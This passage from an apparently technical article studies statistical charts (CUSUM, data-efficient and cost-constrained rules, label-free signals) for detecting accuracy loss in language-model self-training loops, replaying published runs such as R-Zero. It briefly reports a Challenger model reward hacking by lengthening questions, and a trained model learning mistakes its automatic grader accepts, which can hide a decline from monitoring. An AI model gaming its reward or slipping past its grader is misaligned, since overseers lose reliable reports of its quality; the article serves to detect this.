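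If accuracy hasn't fallen, one such audit uses about 225 labels on average and has a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, or about 2.5% over four audits. If accuracy has fallen to 87%, an audit uses about 550 labels on average and has a 63% chance of an alarm. The mean delay is just under four rounds, compared with eight for the every-round CUSUM with a 3% chance of a false alarm. Reviewers still use nearly 900 labels after the loss. Triggered audits therefore shorten the delay much more than they reduce labeling, because reviewers can check as many answers as they need from a single round's model.

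These figures assume that labels are available whenever the test needs them. If the loss begins in round 7, the audits in rounds 3 and 6 will have used about 450 labels. The remaining 750 are more than an average audit needs, but sequential tests vary widely in length, and some audits would run out of labels. Reviewers also have to be available for an unpredictable number of hours.

### Skipping audits after good results

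The sequential audits save labels by stopping early when a round looks healthy. Skipping whole audits also avoids convening reviewers. Banerjee and Veeravalli's *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) turns the CUSUM into a rule for when to skip.

When a good audit would take the statistic below zero, the ordinary CUSUM resets it to zero, but the data-efficient CUSUM keeps the negative value and skips audits until the statistic returns to zero. The statistic rises by a fixed amount, μ, in each skipped round, stopping at zero, and the next round has an audit. The number of skipped audits is therefore the distance below zero divided by μ, rounded up.

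The table applies this to the first seven of the twelve invented audits. It uses μ = 0.43, the average amount by which a healthy audit lowers the statistic.

| Round | Audit result | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 errors | −0.72 |
| 2 | skipped | −0.29 |
| 3 | skipped | 0 |
| 4 | 12 errors | 0.17 |
| 5 | 10 errors | −0.26 |
| 6 | skipped | 0 |
| 7 | 12 errors | 0.17 |

From round 7 on, the statistic equals the ordinary CUSUM and reaches 2.77 in round 12. The rule saved 300 labels by skipping three audits, and it missed no evidence of the loss because all three skipped rounds came before accuracy fell.

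Before a loss occurs, the long-run share of rounds with an audit is about μ/(μ + D), where D is the average fall per healthy audit. Here μ is set equal to D, so the formula gives one half. The true share is a little lower because the rule rounds up the number of skipped audits. In one of the paper's simulations, the formula gave 51% and the measured share was 46%.

#### The guarantee and the comparison with random skipping

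For the same observations, the data-efficient statistic is never above the ordinary CUSUM, so with the same limit it never alarms earlier. The ARL with no loss is therefore still at least e^h. Banerjee and Veeravalli also prove that the mean delay exceeds that of the ordinary CUSUM by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the alarm limit. As the limit rises, this constant becomes small relative to the delay, so the rule is asymptotically optimal.

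Under Lorden's worst-case criterion, this holds only if the statistic has a lower limit. Without one, an exceptionally good audit could cause an arbitrarily long gap in auditing. In the example, an audit with four errors would lower the statistic to −2.2 and cancel the next six audits, half of the loop. A healthy model makes four errors or fewer in about one audit in 42. A lower limit of −0.86 would restrict the gap to two rounds.

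Banerjee and Veeravalli compared the data-efficient CUSUM with random skipping, in which a coin toss decides whether to take each observation. They simulated normal data with a shift of three quarters of a standard deviation. When the data-efficient CUSUM used half of the observations before the change, it was only slightly slower than the ordinary CUSUM and considerably faster than random skipping with the same share. When it used a quarter, it was about six time steps slower than the ordinary CUSUM. Random skipping is slower because it still discards half of the observations after the change, when they are most useful. The data-efficient CUSUM skips few of them because its statistic is then usually above zero.

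#### Using the saved labels

The theory caps the share of observations taken before the change but not the total, so it doesn't cover how to use the saved labels. A developer with a fixed budget can spread them over the remaining rounds. In the example, the 300 saved labels would raise the last six audits from 100 to 150 labels each, so 900 labels would come from after the loss instead of 600. With the limit of 15 points in the usual units, the chance of detecting the loss by round 12 rises from about 30% to about 50%. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the developer fixes the size of each audit before seeing its answers.

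The rule is less useful if accuracy has risen above the baseline. A model at 93% makes seven errors per audit on average, which lowers the statistic by about 1.3 and cancels the next four audits. If accuracy then drops to 87%, several rounds can pass before the next audit. Capping the number of skipped audits limits this delay, as does updating the baseline after a clear improvement. Skipping delays detection less when a gradual loss begins from the baseline, because the missed audits would mostly be early ones that add almost no evidence.

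### A cheap grader between human audits

Instead of skipping a round, a developer could check it with something cheaper than human labels. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) extends the data-efficient CUSUM to several kinds of observation with different costs. The paper is about sensors, such as a motion detector and a more accurate but more expensive camera. In a self-training loop, the expensive observation could be a human audit and the cheap one a batch of answers marked by an automatic grader, such as another language model.

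With two kinds of observation, their rule works as follows:

1. Start at zero and use the expensive observation, adding its log-likelihood score each time, as in the CUSUM.
2. If the statistic reaches the alarm limit, stop.
3. If it falls below zero, switch to the cheap observation and add its scores instead. The statistic cannot go below a floor, which is the value it fell to multiplied by a chosen factor.
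4. When the statistic rises above zero, or after a fixed maximum number of cheap observations, reset it to zero and return to the expensive observation.

Suppose a grader marks 85% of wrong answers and 5% of right answers as wrong. It marks 13% of all answers as wrong when the model's accuracy is 90%, and 15.4% when it is 87%. Each answer marked wrong adds 0.169 to the statistic, and each other answer subtracts 0.028. After a human audit finds nine errors, the statistic is −0.72. In the next round, the grader marks 23 of 150 answers as wrong, which raises the statistic to −0.38. In the following round, it marks 26, which raises the statistic above zero and triggers the next human audit.

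The rule has the same false-alarm guarantee as the CUSUM, and its worst-case delay is within a constant of the delay from using the expensive observation every time. In simulations with normal data, Lubenia and Banerjee set the rule to use each kind of observation half of the time. The change shifted the cheap observation by 0.75 standard deviations and the expensive one by 1. The rule detected the change sooner than one that switched at random in the same proportion, but later than using the expensive observation alone. The rule can achieve any ratio between the two kinds, and it performed better the more often it used the expensive one.

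#### What the grader has to do

The 2025 theory assumes that a change affects every kind of observation, and that the distributions before and after the change are known. When the observations come from a grader, this means that a loss of accuracy must change how often the grader marks answers wrong, by an amount the developer knows.

A self-training loop can easily break this assumption. If the same grader picks the training answers, the model may learn to make mistakes that the grader accepts. Suppose the three extra wrong answers in every hundred pass as often as right answers do. The grader then still marks 13% as wrong, so checking more answers with it won't reveal the loss.

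Two features of the rule limit the harm a faulty grader can do. The statistic resets to zero whenever the rule switches from grader checks back to human audits, so only human audits can trigger an alarm, and a faulty grader can't make false alarms more frequent. The rule also caps the number of consecutive grader checks, which limits how long the grader can delay a human audit. The proof of the delay bound relies on this cap and not on the quality of the grader checks. But a useless grader would still slow detection. After the step loss, about one human audit in three has 11 errors or fewer, which lowers the statistic and can start another run of grader checks. With a cap of three, each run delays the next human audit by up to three rounds.

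#### The robust version

Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) extended their earlier rule in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* so that it no longer requires knowing exactly how results change. The developer specifies a range of possible changes for each kind of observation and designs the rule for the hardest one to detect. The rule gives priority to the kind of observation that is most informative in its worst case, which may not be the most informative for the change that actually occurs.

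In the paper's example, three kinds of observation have true shifts of 2.5, 2.25 and 2 standard deviations, with the most uncertainty about the largest. Their smallest plausible shifts are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, respectively, so the rule ranks the third kind best. The rule suits the choice between a grader and human labels. With the error rates above, a batch of 1,000 grades would carry about five times as much information as 100 human labels, but in the worst case the grades could carry almost none. The worst case for reliable labels depends only on the size of the accuracy loss.

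The robust rule still requires every observation's results to differ after the change, even in the worst case. A grader that might miss every new mistake fails this condition. The developer would have to leave it out and skip rounds, or find evidence that some minimum share of new mistakes will always show up in its results.

The paper illustrates the saving with one simulated run in which the change came at step 50. Before the change, the robust rule used the best observation six times, while a CUSUM that always used it did so 49 times, and the two had similar detection delays. With these settings, the robust rule used the best observation 15% of the time over the long run and no observation 45% of the time. In a 12-round loop, 15% would mean about two human audits.

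### Choosing a schedule for twelve rounds

Auditing every round is best for catching a collapse, for finding when a loss began, and for loops in which model accuracy varies by a point or more from round to round. Periodic audits are better when each review session has a large fixed cost, and slightly better for detecting a modest step loss when the models are stable.

Triggered audits work best when reviewers are available at short notice and the loss is likely to begin late, because labels can then be saved during the healthy rounds. If the loss begins in round 1, extra labels after a bad result only move spending earlier, though this still limits the number of rounds trained on worse data. In the example, it would be sensible to run a small audit at least every third round to avoid long gaps. Some labels could be held back for a larger check when the chart rises, which would shorten the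 delay in detecting a loss.

A trigger also has to bring in labels faster than the loop finishes rounds. *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Policy for Quickest Change Detection with Observation-Switching Cost* (Lau and Tay, 2019) studies detection when switching between kinds of observation carries a penalty. Lau and Tay expect a well-designed policy that responds to the data to beat a preset one, except where responding is slow. Their example is a satellite whose sensors can take more than 1,000 readings a second but need 600 to 800 milliseconds to exchange a message with the ground. Waiting for instructions before each reading would cut the rate to fewer than two a second, so a preset plan could detect a change sooner. A self-training loop has the same problem if a round finishes overnight but booking reviewers takes a week.

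The optimality theorems for triggered rules help little in choosing between these schedules. Xie and colleagues call a rule second-order optimal if its delay stays within a constant of the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. A constant of six steps is minor in a process that runs for thousands of steps. In the example, however, the mean delay with audits in every round is ten rounds, so adding six would put the delay past the end of the loop. First-order optimality, which the robust rule has, is weaker because it only requires the ratio of the rule's delay to the best possible delay to approach 1.

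Formulas for the share of rounds with an audit have a similar limitation. In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, the formula predicted 26% for one setting, but the measured share was 25% with an alarm limit of 6 and only 16% with a limit of 1. The formula also gives a long-run average, which may not fit a short loop because every loop starts with an audit. Someone planning 12 rounds would learn more from simulating several thousand loops with the actual budget, the planned limit and a range of rounds in which the loss could begin.

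## What measured self-training runs look like on a chart

The charts above used invented or calculated audit results. Several research groups have measured accuracy round by round in real self-training loops. The charts below use their figures to show when an alarm would have sounded, treating each published percentage as if an audit had measured it exactly.

### R-Zero's training labels

In each round of R-Zero, a Challenger writes 8,000 questions and a Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the training label, and the Solver trains on a question only if between three and seven of its ten answers match that label. This rule removes questions that are too easy and questions whose answers vary so much that the label is probably unreliable.

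Huang and colleagues checked these training labels twice for their 4-billion-parameter model. In the first check, they took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the labels with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which they assumed were always right. In the second, they used Gemini, a Google model, and included a fourth round. The paper mentions 500 questions for the second check but doesn't make clear whether that is the number per round. Every figure is a multiple of 0.2 points, which fits 500 per round. The last column is the Solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks, which was about 42.6 before training.

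| Round | Training labels correct (GPT-4o) | Training labels correct (Gemini) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.52 |

The first drop in the GPT-4o column is 10 points. At 79% accuracy, an audit of 200 labels has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the drop is 3.5 standard errors and a Shewhart chart signals in round 2. A CUSUM with the usual allowance of half a standard error and a limit of five standard errors reaches 3.0 in round 2 and 8.0 in round 3, so it signals one round later.

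The figure of 3.5 is correct only if 79% is an exact baseline, but 79% was measured on 200 questions. The difference between the two audits has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the fall is 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about once in 90 times. By round 3 the fall is 16 points, or 3.6 standard errors by this stricter calculation.

The fall is clearer in the Gemini figures, where accuracy drops 14.8 points in one round. If each audit had 500 questions, that is nearly five standard errors, counting the sampling error in both audits. Even with the 100 labels of the running example, the drop would be 3.3 standard errors from a known baseline of 71%, and a Shewhart chart would be more likely than not to give an alarm in round 2.

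The two judges differ by 8 points in round 1 and by 14 in round 3, and sampling error does not easily explain the second gap. A developer who switched judges partway through a loop could mistake the switch for an accuracy loss, or miss a real loss. Both judges are models, and their answers may become less reliable as the questions get harder, in which case part of the measured fall comes from the judge.

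### From bad labels to a worse model

R-Zero's benchmark average kept rising in rounds 2 and 3 while the training labels got worse, and it first fell in round 4. Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds in *R-Diverse*, and the average kept falling. The 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 49.1 after round 3 to 42.9 after round 5, losing nearly all the gain from the first three rounds. An 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 54.7 to 53.1.

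The label chart would have raised an alarm two rounds before the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark average fell. A developer who stopped at that alarm would have kept a model scoring 48.4, missing the 0.7 points that round 3 added but, judging by the rerun, avoiding a final score about 5.5 points lower.

A chart of benchmark accuracy could easily have missed the collapse. A CUSUM with its baseline at the untrained model's 42.6 would have stayed at zero throughout, because even the collapsed model scores slightly higher. The falls in benchmark accuracy are also small compared with those in the labels. An audit of 100 fresh questions has a standard error of 5 points at about 50% accuracy, so the drop from 49.1 to 42.9 is only 1.2 standard errors. The drop is clear with thousands of questions, which a developer can use without drawing on the labeling budget because benchmarks come with reference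 answers.

#### Causes other than label errors

Huang and colleagues doubt that the falling label accuracy caused the collapse. In an appendix, they report the same Gemini check for three model sizes, with almost the same label accuracies at each size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's labels were 70.6%, 53.4%, 50.8% and 44.0% correct over four rounds, close to the larger model's 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2%. But the smallest model performed best after round 1, while the 4-billion-parameter model performed best after round 3. They found no accuracy threshold at which models began to decline. They suggest that training only on self-made data may narrow the model's range or amplify its biases.

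This comparison shows that label accuracy alone isn't enough to predict when a model will start to decline. The errors may still be harmful, because a larger model may tolerate more of them before it gets worse.

Li and colleagues give some evidence for the other cause. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question had the same meaning as any of its three nearest neighbours from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. Their version of the loop keeps a memory of past questions, penalises the Challenger for repeating them, and mixes old questions into the Solver's training. In that version, repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds, reaching 52.6. Without the memory, its final score was 3 points lower.

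A self-training loop can fail in a way that a chart of label accuracy doesn't measure. Repetition also makes the audits less independent, much as reusing a fixed set of questions does.

Benchmark scores and the accuracy of training labels do not always move together. When Huang and colleagues used a single model as both Challenger and Solver, the benchmark average fell in every round after the first, from 47.31 to 46.95, 45.57 and 43.89. Label accuracy went from 63.4% to 46.6%, 32.6% and 33.8%. In the last round, the benchmark average had its steepest fall even though label accuracy rose by about a point.

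### A slow loss over twelve rounds

R-Zero's label accuracy fell so fast that detecting the drop didn't require accumulating evidence across rounds. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, report a much slower fall in a loop that builds hard problems out of easy ones. A small model learns to find a route through a one-room grid. In each round, the method joins rooms with corridors and combines the model's routes for the separate rooms with the moves through the corridors to make a training label for the whole chain. The model then trains to solve the chain in one go. The chains grow by one room a round, from two rooms in round 1 to 13 in round 12.

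After training, Shin and colleagues checked the labels for each round's longest chains by following the routes to see whether they reached the goal. The share of correct labels fell from 99.1% in round 1 to 93.8% in round 12, a drop of 5.3 points, or about half a point a round.

Suppose the loss followed a straight line between these two end points and each round's audit had 100 labels. A suitable CUSUM is designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%. With the log-likelihood weights from earlier, a wrong label scores ln(0.03/0.01) = +1.099 and a right one scores ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.020. In the version kept by hand, each audit adds the number of errors minus 1.8 to the running total. If the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 4 and the error rate stays at 1%, the chance of a false alarm over 12 rounds is about 2%.

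| Round | Labels correct (straight line) | Expected errors in 100 | CUSUM (limit 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 98.1% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 97.2% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 96.7% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 96.2% | 3.8 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes in round 7, when 96% of the labels are still correct. Sampling error can shift the alarm by about two rounds either way. With that error included, the chart has about a 50% chance of an alarm by round 6 and a 70% chance by round 7.

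A Shewhart chart does nearly as well as the CUSUM here, but only with a carefully chosen limit. The usual limit of three standard errors works out to four errors, and because so few errors are expected, a healthy loop has a 20% chance of reaching it at least once in 12 rounds. Raising the limit to five errors cuts that risk to 4%, still twice the CUSUM's, and gives a 63% chance of an alarm by round 7. Accumulating evidence across rounds therefore helps, though less than it does for a step loss.

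The study's audit used far more than 100 labels, because a program can follow a route at almost no cost. With 15,000 new chains of each length, the standard error in round 1 is under 0.1 points, so a fall of half a point would show at once. Accumulating evidence across rounds is necessary when labels are expensive.

#### A fall that longer problems explain

The alarm in round 7 would reflect a real drop in label accuracy, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model was getting worse. A label for a 13-room chain is correct only if all 13 routes are, so longer chains have more chances to go wrong. If errors in different rooms are independent, 99.1% accuracy on two rooms implies 99.55% accuracy per room. At that rate, 94.3% of 13-room labels would be correct, close to the measured 93.8%. The error rate per room has barely changed, from about 0.45% to 0.49%. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy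 on whole chains of 2 to 13 rooms rose from zero to 80.9%.

Loops that began with a weaker model show the same effect more strongly. When the starting models solved 79.9% of one-room grids, the two-room labels in the first round were 61.9% correct and the 13-room labels in the last round were 22.9% correct. Any chart would have given an alarm, but the same calculation puts accuracy per room at about 79% in the first round and 89% in the last, so the models had become better at solving individual rooms.

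Shin and colleagues also ran a three-round loop on Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. The model writes one command for each step of a task, and the method joins these into pipelines of two commands in the first round, three in the second and four in the third. The labels were 90.6%, 83.6% and 80.6% correct. With the running example's baseline of 90% and allowance of 1.5 points, the CUSUM totals are 0, 4.9 and 12.8 points. The chart raises an alarm in round 3 if the limit is 12 points, but not if it is 15.

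Accuracy per command works out at 95.2%, 94.2% and 94.8%, again almost constant. The model itself was improving, and between rounds 1 and 3 its accuracy on six-command pipelines rose by 21.4 points. (Another breakdown in the paper puts the wrong labels for four-command pipelines at 30.3%, not the 19.4% implied here. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which would be enough to put the total far over either limit.)

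In a third task, long addition, the errors came from the rule for joining the pieces, which adds blocks of digits separately and writes the sums side by side. This gives a wrong answer whenever a carry crosses from one block to the next. Only 38.0% of the labels were correct in the first round and 3.2% in the last. If the chart's baseline had come from the first round, 38% would have counted as normal, so whoever runs the training has to decide beforehand what accuracy is acceptable. When a filter rejected problems with such carries, more than 96% of the labels were correct in every round.

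### Harder questions or a worse model

The added difficulty is easy to count in the grid and Bash tasks but not in R-Zero, where nobody directly sets the difficulty of the Challenger's questions. Huang and colleagues measured it by testing four versions of the Solver on the 200 questions from each round, with GPT-4o's answers as the reference.

| Questions from | Untrained model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
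|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

Each column shows one model's accuracy on every set of questions. The model after round 1 scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third, which suggests that the questions got harder. Each row shows how accuracy on one set changed as training continued. On the first set, it rose from 48% to 61%. Over the same three rounds, training-label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, so a chart of the labels would have raised an alarm while the model was improving on every set of questions.

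With 200 questions in each cell, a difference between two sets has a standard error of about 5 points. The 12-point fall for the model produced by round 1 is 2.4 standard errors. Small differences in this table mean little, since even the untrained model scored higher on the round 2 questions than on the round 1 questions.

Question difficulty may not explain the whole fall in label accuracy. The Solver labels each set of questions before training on it, so the untrained model labelled the first set and the model from after round 1 labelled the second. The second labeller scored 53% on its questions and the first scored 48%, yet the second set of labels was 10 points less accurate. Voting over ten answers raised accuracy by 31 points in round 1 but only by 16 and 18 points in the next two rounds, possibly because the Solver's wrong answers had begun to agree with each other. That would be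 a change in the model rather than in the questions, but the samples are too small to be sure.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, used a fixed outside model to measure the difficulty of R-Zero's questions. They took questions from different stages of training, had Gemini supply the reference answers, and recorded how often an untrained 8-billion-parameter model got them wrong. The error rate rose as training went on. They attribute this mainly to the questions getting longer, not to a need for deeper reasoning, and call it a form of reward hacking, in which the Challenger finds an easy way to earn its reward.

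#### Accuracy that stays near one half

Auditing the Solver's answers to each round's new questions, rather than the training labels, would show almost nothing in a loop like R-Zero, because the Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the Solver's answers agree.

Li and colleagues tested five rounds of their own loop in the same way as Huang and colleagues, with 200 questions a round scored against GPT-4o's answers. At the start of each round, the current Solver scored 47.5%, 50.5%, 49.5%, 48.0% and 47.0% on that round's questions. No chart would give an alarm on this series. Over the same five rounds, accuracy on the first set of questions rose from 47.5% to 60.5%. The questions also got harder, as the model from after round 1 scored 55% on the first set and 41% on the fifth. The rising difficulty hid almost all of the improvement. A decline could be hidden too, because a Challenger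 that aims for questions the Solver gets right half the time will pose easier ones to a weaker Solver.

### Loops whose labels improved

Label accuracy doesn't fall in every self-training loop. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called EasyRL that starts with 2,000 easy mathematics problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trains on the easy problems. It then answers each hard problem twice and keeps the answer as a training label if both attempts agree. If they disagree, the model reconsiders its answers, and the problem waits for a later round if the result is still too uncertain.

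Over three rounds, the accuracy of the model's answers to the unlabelled problems rose steadily, even though the problems it selected got harder. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the selected problems in the third round had an average difficulty of 7.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.9 for the whole pool. A CUSUM chart for drops in label accuracy would have stayed at zero. However, every round also trains on the 2,000 problems with known answers, so the loop has an outside reference that R-Zero lacks.

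This model's benchmark average rose from 45.3 after round 1 to 46.6 and then 50.6. The average gives equal weight to five mathematics benchmarks, one of which has only 30 questions and another 40. Four more correct answers on the 30-question benchmark and two more on the 40-question one account for 3.7 of the 4.0 points in the last increase. A developer who charts a benchmark average should weight it by the number of questions, so that a few answers don't hide a loss or cause a false alarm.

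Shin and colleagues found another rise, on questions that need several facts in sequence. The model answers each sub-question in turn, and its last answer becomes the training label for the whole question. With a 9-billion-parameter model, label accuracy rose even though the questions had more steps each round: 65.2% on two-step questions in round 1, 66.5% on three-step questions in round 2, and 70.5% on four-step questions in round 3.

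The final answers improved, but the share of wrong answers at the first step rose from 8.9% to 13.2%, and the share of labels that were correct despite a wrong step rose from 8.9% to 36.8%. Part of these increases may come from the scoring, which accepted alternative names for the final label but not for the steps. Still, final accuracy can rise while the reasoning behind the answers gets less reliable, and an audit of final answers alone would not detect this.

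### What to put on the chart in a loop that writes its own questions

Training-label accuracy measures the quality of the data that the next model will learn from, so a fall, whatever caused it, is a reason to check the labelling rule. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions measures whether the model has become worse.

In R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter loop, the label chart gave the earlier warning by two rounds. With the smallest model, the alarm would have come in round 2, when performance began to decline. But label accuracy also fell in the grid and Bash loops, where the model kept improving to the end. An early label alarm is therefore a reason to check the model, but not enough on its own to justify stopping the loop.

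Comparing the current model with a frozen one, as for gradual losses, can separate a change in the model from a change in question difficulty if both models label the same new questions. The reviewer has to find each correct answer only once to mark both models, so the comparison adds little work. Hospitals use a related method when they adjust charts of surgical deaths for how ill each patient was before the operation.

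None of the groups reports using its audits as a control chart to stop or restart a loop. Shin and colleagues say they audited the saved labels only after training, never used the audit to choose which labels to keep, and ran every round to completion. The replayed charts also rely on hindsight. The grid chart is set to detect a rise from 1% to 3% because the published figures begin at 0.9%, but a developer starting that loop would have had to estimate the first figure with their own audit. An audit of 100 labels would have found no errors about 40% of the time.

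## Tests of triggers that need no labels

Every chart in the last section needed reference answers. A developer could instead chart a label-free signal, such as training loss or self-agreement, and pay for labels only after an alarm. Testing whether such a signal responds when accuracy falls requires knowing what the model has learned and lost at each stage of training, which is rarely possible with natural data.

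### Encoders with a known loss

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, built such a case with image encoders, models that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The images came from a simplified simulator of a particle detector. Three known factors determined each image, two coordinates for the shape of a pattern and one value for its energy. Training was self-supervised, so it used no labels. The encoder received pairs of images with the same factors but different random grain. The training objective rewarded similar outputs for the two images, and a second term, SIGReg, pushed the outputs towards a normal distribution.

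At each saved checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and tested how well a linear formula could recover the three factors from its features. The score, called readability, is the share of a factor's variance that the formula explains on new images, averaged over the three factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, fell sharply by 0.14 to 0.28, and never returned to its peak. The training loss kept trending downward throughout. Each encoder had lost one combination of the three factors and kept the others readable.

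Kakati followed eleven label-free signals through these declines, including the loss, SIGReg, and several measures of how the features spread out. Most kept improving. At every checkpoint after the decline began, eight of the eleven were better in the declining runs than in comparable runs that did not decline. One of the eight was RankMe, which measures how many directions the features effectively use. A fall in RankMe is a standard warning of collapse, but here it rose because it measures how evenly the features spread, not what they encode. Only α-ReQ was worse in the declining runs throughout.

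Earlier studies had mostly validated these signals by comparing different trained models. A signal can rank finished models well and still fail to track changes in a single model during training.

The signals were no better for choosing a checkpoint to go back to. In 28 runs that declined, the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the one with the highest RankMe always came at or after the start of the decline. The median drop in readability was 0.21, the same as from keeping the final model.

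### Calibrating three charts on control runs

Kakati ran a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, an EWMA with a weight of 0.2, and a Page–Hinkley chart on every signal. The Page–Hinkley chart, which dates from 1971, keeps a running total of its input minus 0.5. It gives an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point so far, or fallen far enough below its highest. The test for a rise is identical to Page's CUSUM. In the test for a fall, the distance below the highest point grows by 0.5 at every step even when the input is zero, so the limit has to come from runs as long as the ones the chart will monitor.

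A signal such as training loss has no fixed baseline, since it is supposed to change during training. Kakati took the baseline from control runs that did not decline, four for each of two network widths. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the signal's change over the last ten epochs (an epoch here is 64,000 new examples) and subtract the median change in the control runs at the same point in training.
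2. Divide by the usual variability of the control runs. The CUSUM and EWMA use this value directly, and the Page–Hinkley chart uses its running sum, which follows the level of the signal.
3. Set the alarm limit at 1.1 times the highest value that the chart reaches on any control run, with each control compared against the other three.

Kakati designed this procedure after seeing the results of an earlier one. The earlier procedure compared each run with its own values from epochs 30 to 60, but seven of the 26 declines began inside that window. Kakati notes that neither procedure guarantees a particular false-alarm rate.

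The false-alarm rate can still be estimated. If a new healthy run behaves like the four controls, it has a one in five chance of reaching a higher value than all of them. Setting the limit 10% above the highest control value lowers that chance by an unknown amount. For each pairing of signal and chart, 13 healthy runs should therefore produce at most two or three false alarms on average. A developer who wanted a false-alarm probability of 5% by this method would need 19 control runs, each a complete self-training loop that somebody has checked and found healthy.

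### Nine timely alarms in 26 declines

Kakati counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the start of the decline. Checkpoints were ten epochs apart, so the window covered three of them. The best result for any signal, over all three charts and both procedures, was nine timely alarms in 26 declines, which three signals achieved.

| Signal | What it measures | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
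|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Effective dimension of the features | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| α-ReQ, uncentred | How fast the variance falls off across directions | 9 | 5 |
| SIGReg | Distance of the outputs from a normal distribution | 9 | 2 |

The count was six for RankMe, four for the training loss, and three for the standard LiDAR score, another measure of effective dimension. All of these are the best of several attempts, chosen after seeing the results, so a developer who chooses one signal and one chart beforehand should expect fewer.

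TwoNN and α-ReQ were about as likely to give an alarm in a healthy run as to give a timely alarm in a declining one. They also gave well over the two or three false alarms that the calibration implies, which suggests that the control runs did not represent healthy runs with other settings well. SIGReg looks better, but six of its nine timely alarms came from the wider of the two networks. Even SIGReg would have missed the start of about two in three declines if used to decide when to buy labels.

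The three charts were two-sided, so an unusually fast improvement could also cause an alarm. A chart that responded only to worsening signals would probably have performed even less well, because most of the signals were improving.

### A variant that worked by accident

One version of LiDAR detected nearly every decline. LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the feature directions, after discounting the variation inside each group. Normally, the images in each group are made in the same way as a training pair, sharing both shape and energy. In the first evaluation, Kakati mistakenly used groups in which every image had the same energy but a newly drawn shape.

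With those groups and the control-run procedure, the CUSUM and EWMA charts gave timely alarms for 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and a false alarm in at most one of the 13 healthy runs. They detected at most one decline with the correct groups.

The mistake made the groups differ mainly in energy, so the strongest direction in the comparison followed energy. As the encoder captured less information about energy, that direction weakened, the spread became more even, and the score rose. Kakati checked this by adding noise to the features of healthy runs. Noise along the energy direction caused timely alarms in 12 to 14 of 21 runs, while noise along the shape direction caused none.

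No real training run could use this variant. To build the groups, a developer would have to know which factors describe shape and which describes energy, and be able to redraw the shape without altering the energy. That knowledge amounts to a label. The score is also a misleading measure of quality because it rises during the decline. In all 28 declining runs, the checkpoint with the best score came at or after the start of the decline.

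A useful lesson from the accident for a self-training loop, though I think a modest one, is that an easily collected signal becomes informative when someone builds known answers into it.

 A program that writes arithmetic problems along with their solutions does this at almost no cost, although it tests only arithmetic.

### How far the result carries

Kakati's evidence comes from one image generator, small encoders and a reduced version of one training method. The masked autoencoder, a different method that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, showed no decline in ten runs on the same images. The alarm limits came from control runs with a different distribution of shapes. Kakati also points out that these signals may still contain some trace of the decline, even though three standard charts failed.

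The encoders also never trained on labels they had produced, so they had no wrong answers to pass from one round to the next. Most of the eleven signals describe features instead of answers, and a self-training developer would recognise only the training loss. The experiment therefore shows that a loss and a whole set of standard signals can improve while a model gets worse, but it does not estimate how often this happens in a self-training loop.

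### Request-and-Reverify

A noisy signal can still be useful if each alarm is checked against labels before anyone acts on it. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) tests this idea on classifiers whose incoming data change over time. The first layer of the method uses no labels. When it raises an alarm, the method requests labels for a window of data on either side of the suspected change and runs a second test on them to confirm or reject the alarm.

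Their better version, HHT-CU, uses the classifier's uncertainty in the first layer. For each input, it measures the distance between the classifier's probabilities and a fully confident answer. It then compares the average uncertainty up to a cut-off point with the average over the whole stretch, and gives an alarm if the second is higher by more than

√((K − 1)/K) × √( m/(2n(n + m)) × ln(1/α) ),

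where K is the number of classes, n and m are the numbers of inputs before and after the cut-off, and α is the significance level. With two classes, 1,000 inputs on each side and α = 1%, the average has to rise by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 0.71. The second layer trains a classifier on one side of the suspected change and tests it on the other, then repeats this with the data shuffled. If the real split gives much larger errors than the shuffled ones, the change is genuine.

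The other version, HHT-AG, tests each input variable separately for a change in distribution, then uses labels to check whether the relation between that variable and the right answer has changed.

Yu and colleagues tested both on eight synthetic datasets, each with four sudden changes, and on three real datasets. On seven of the synthetic datasets, HHT-CU requested labels for 13% to 35% of the data. The table gives the results for one of the real datasets, USENET1, alongside those of DDM, a common method that needs a label for every input.

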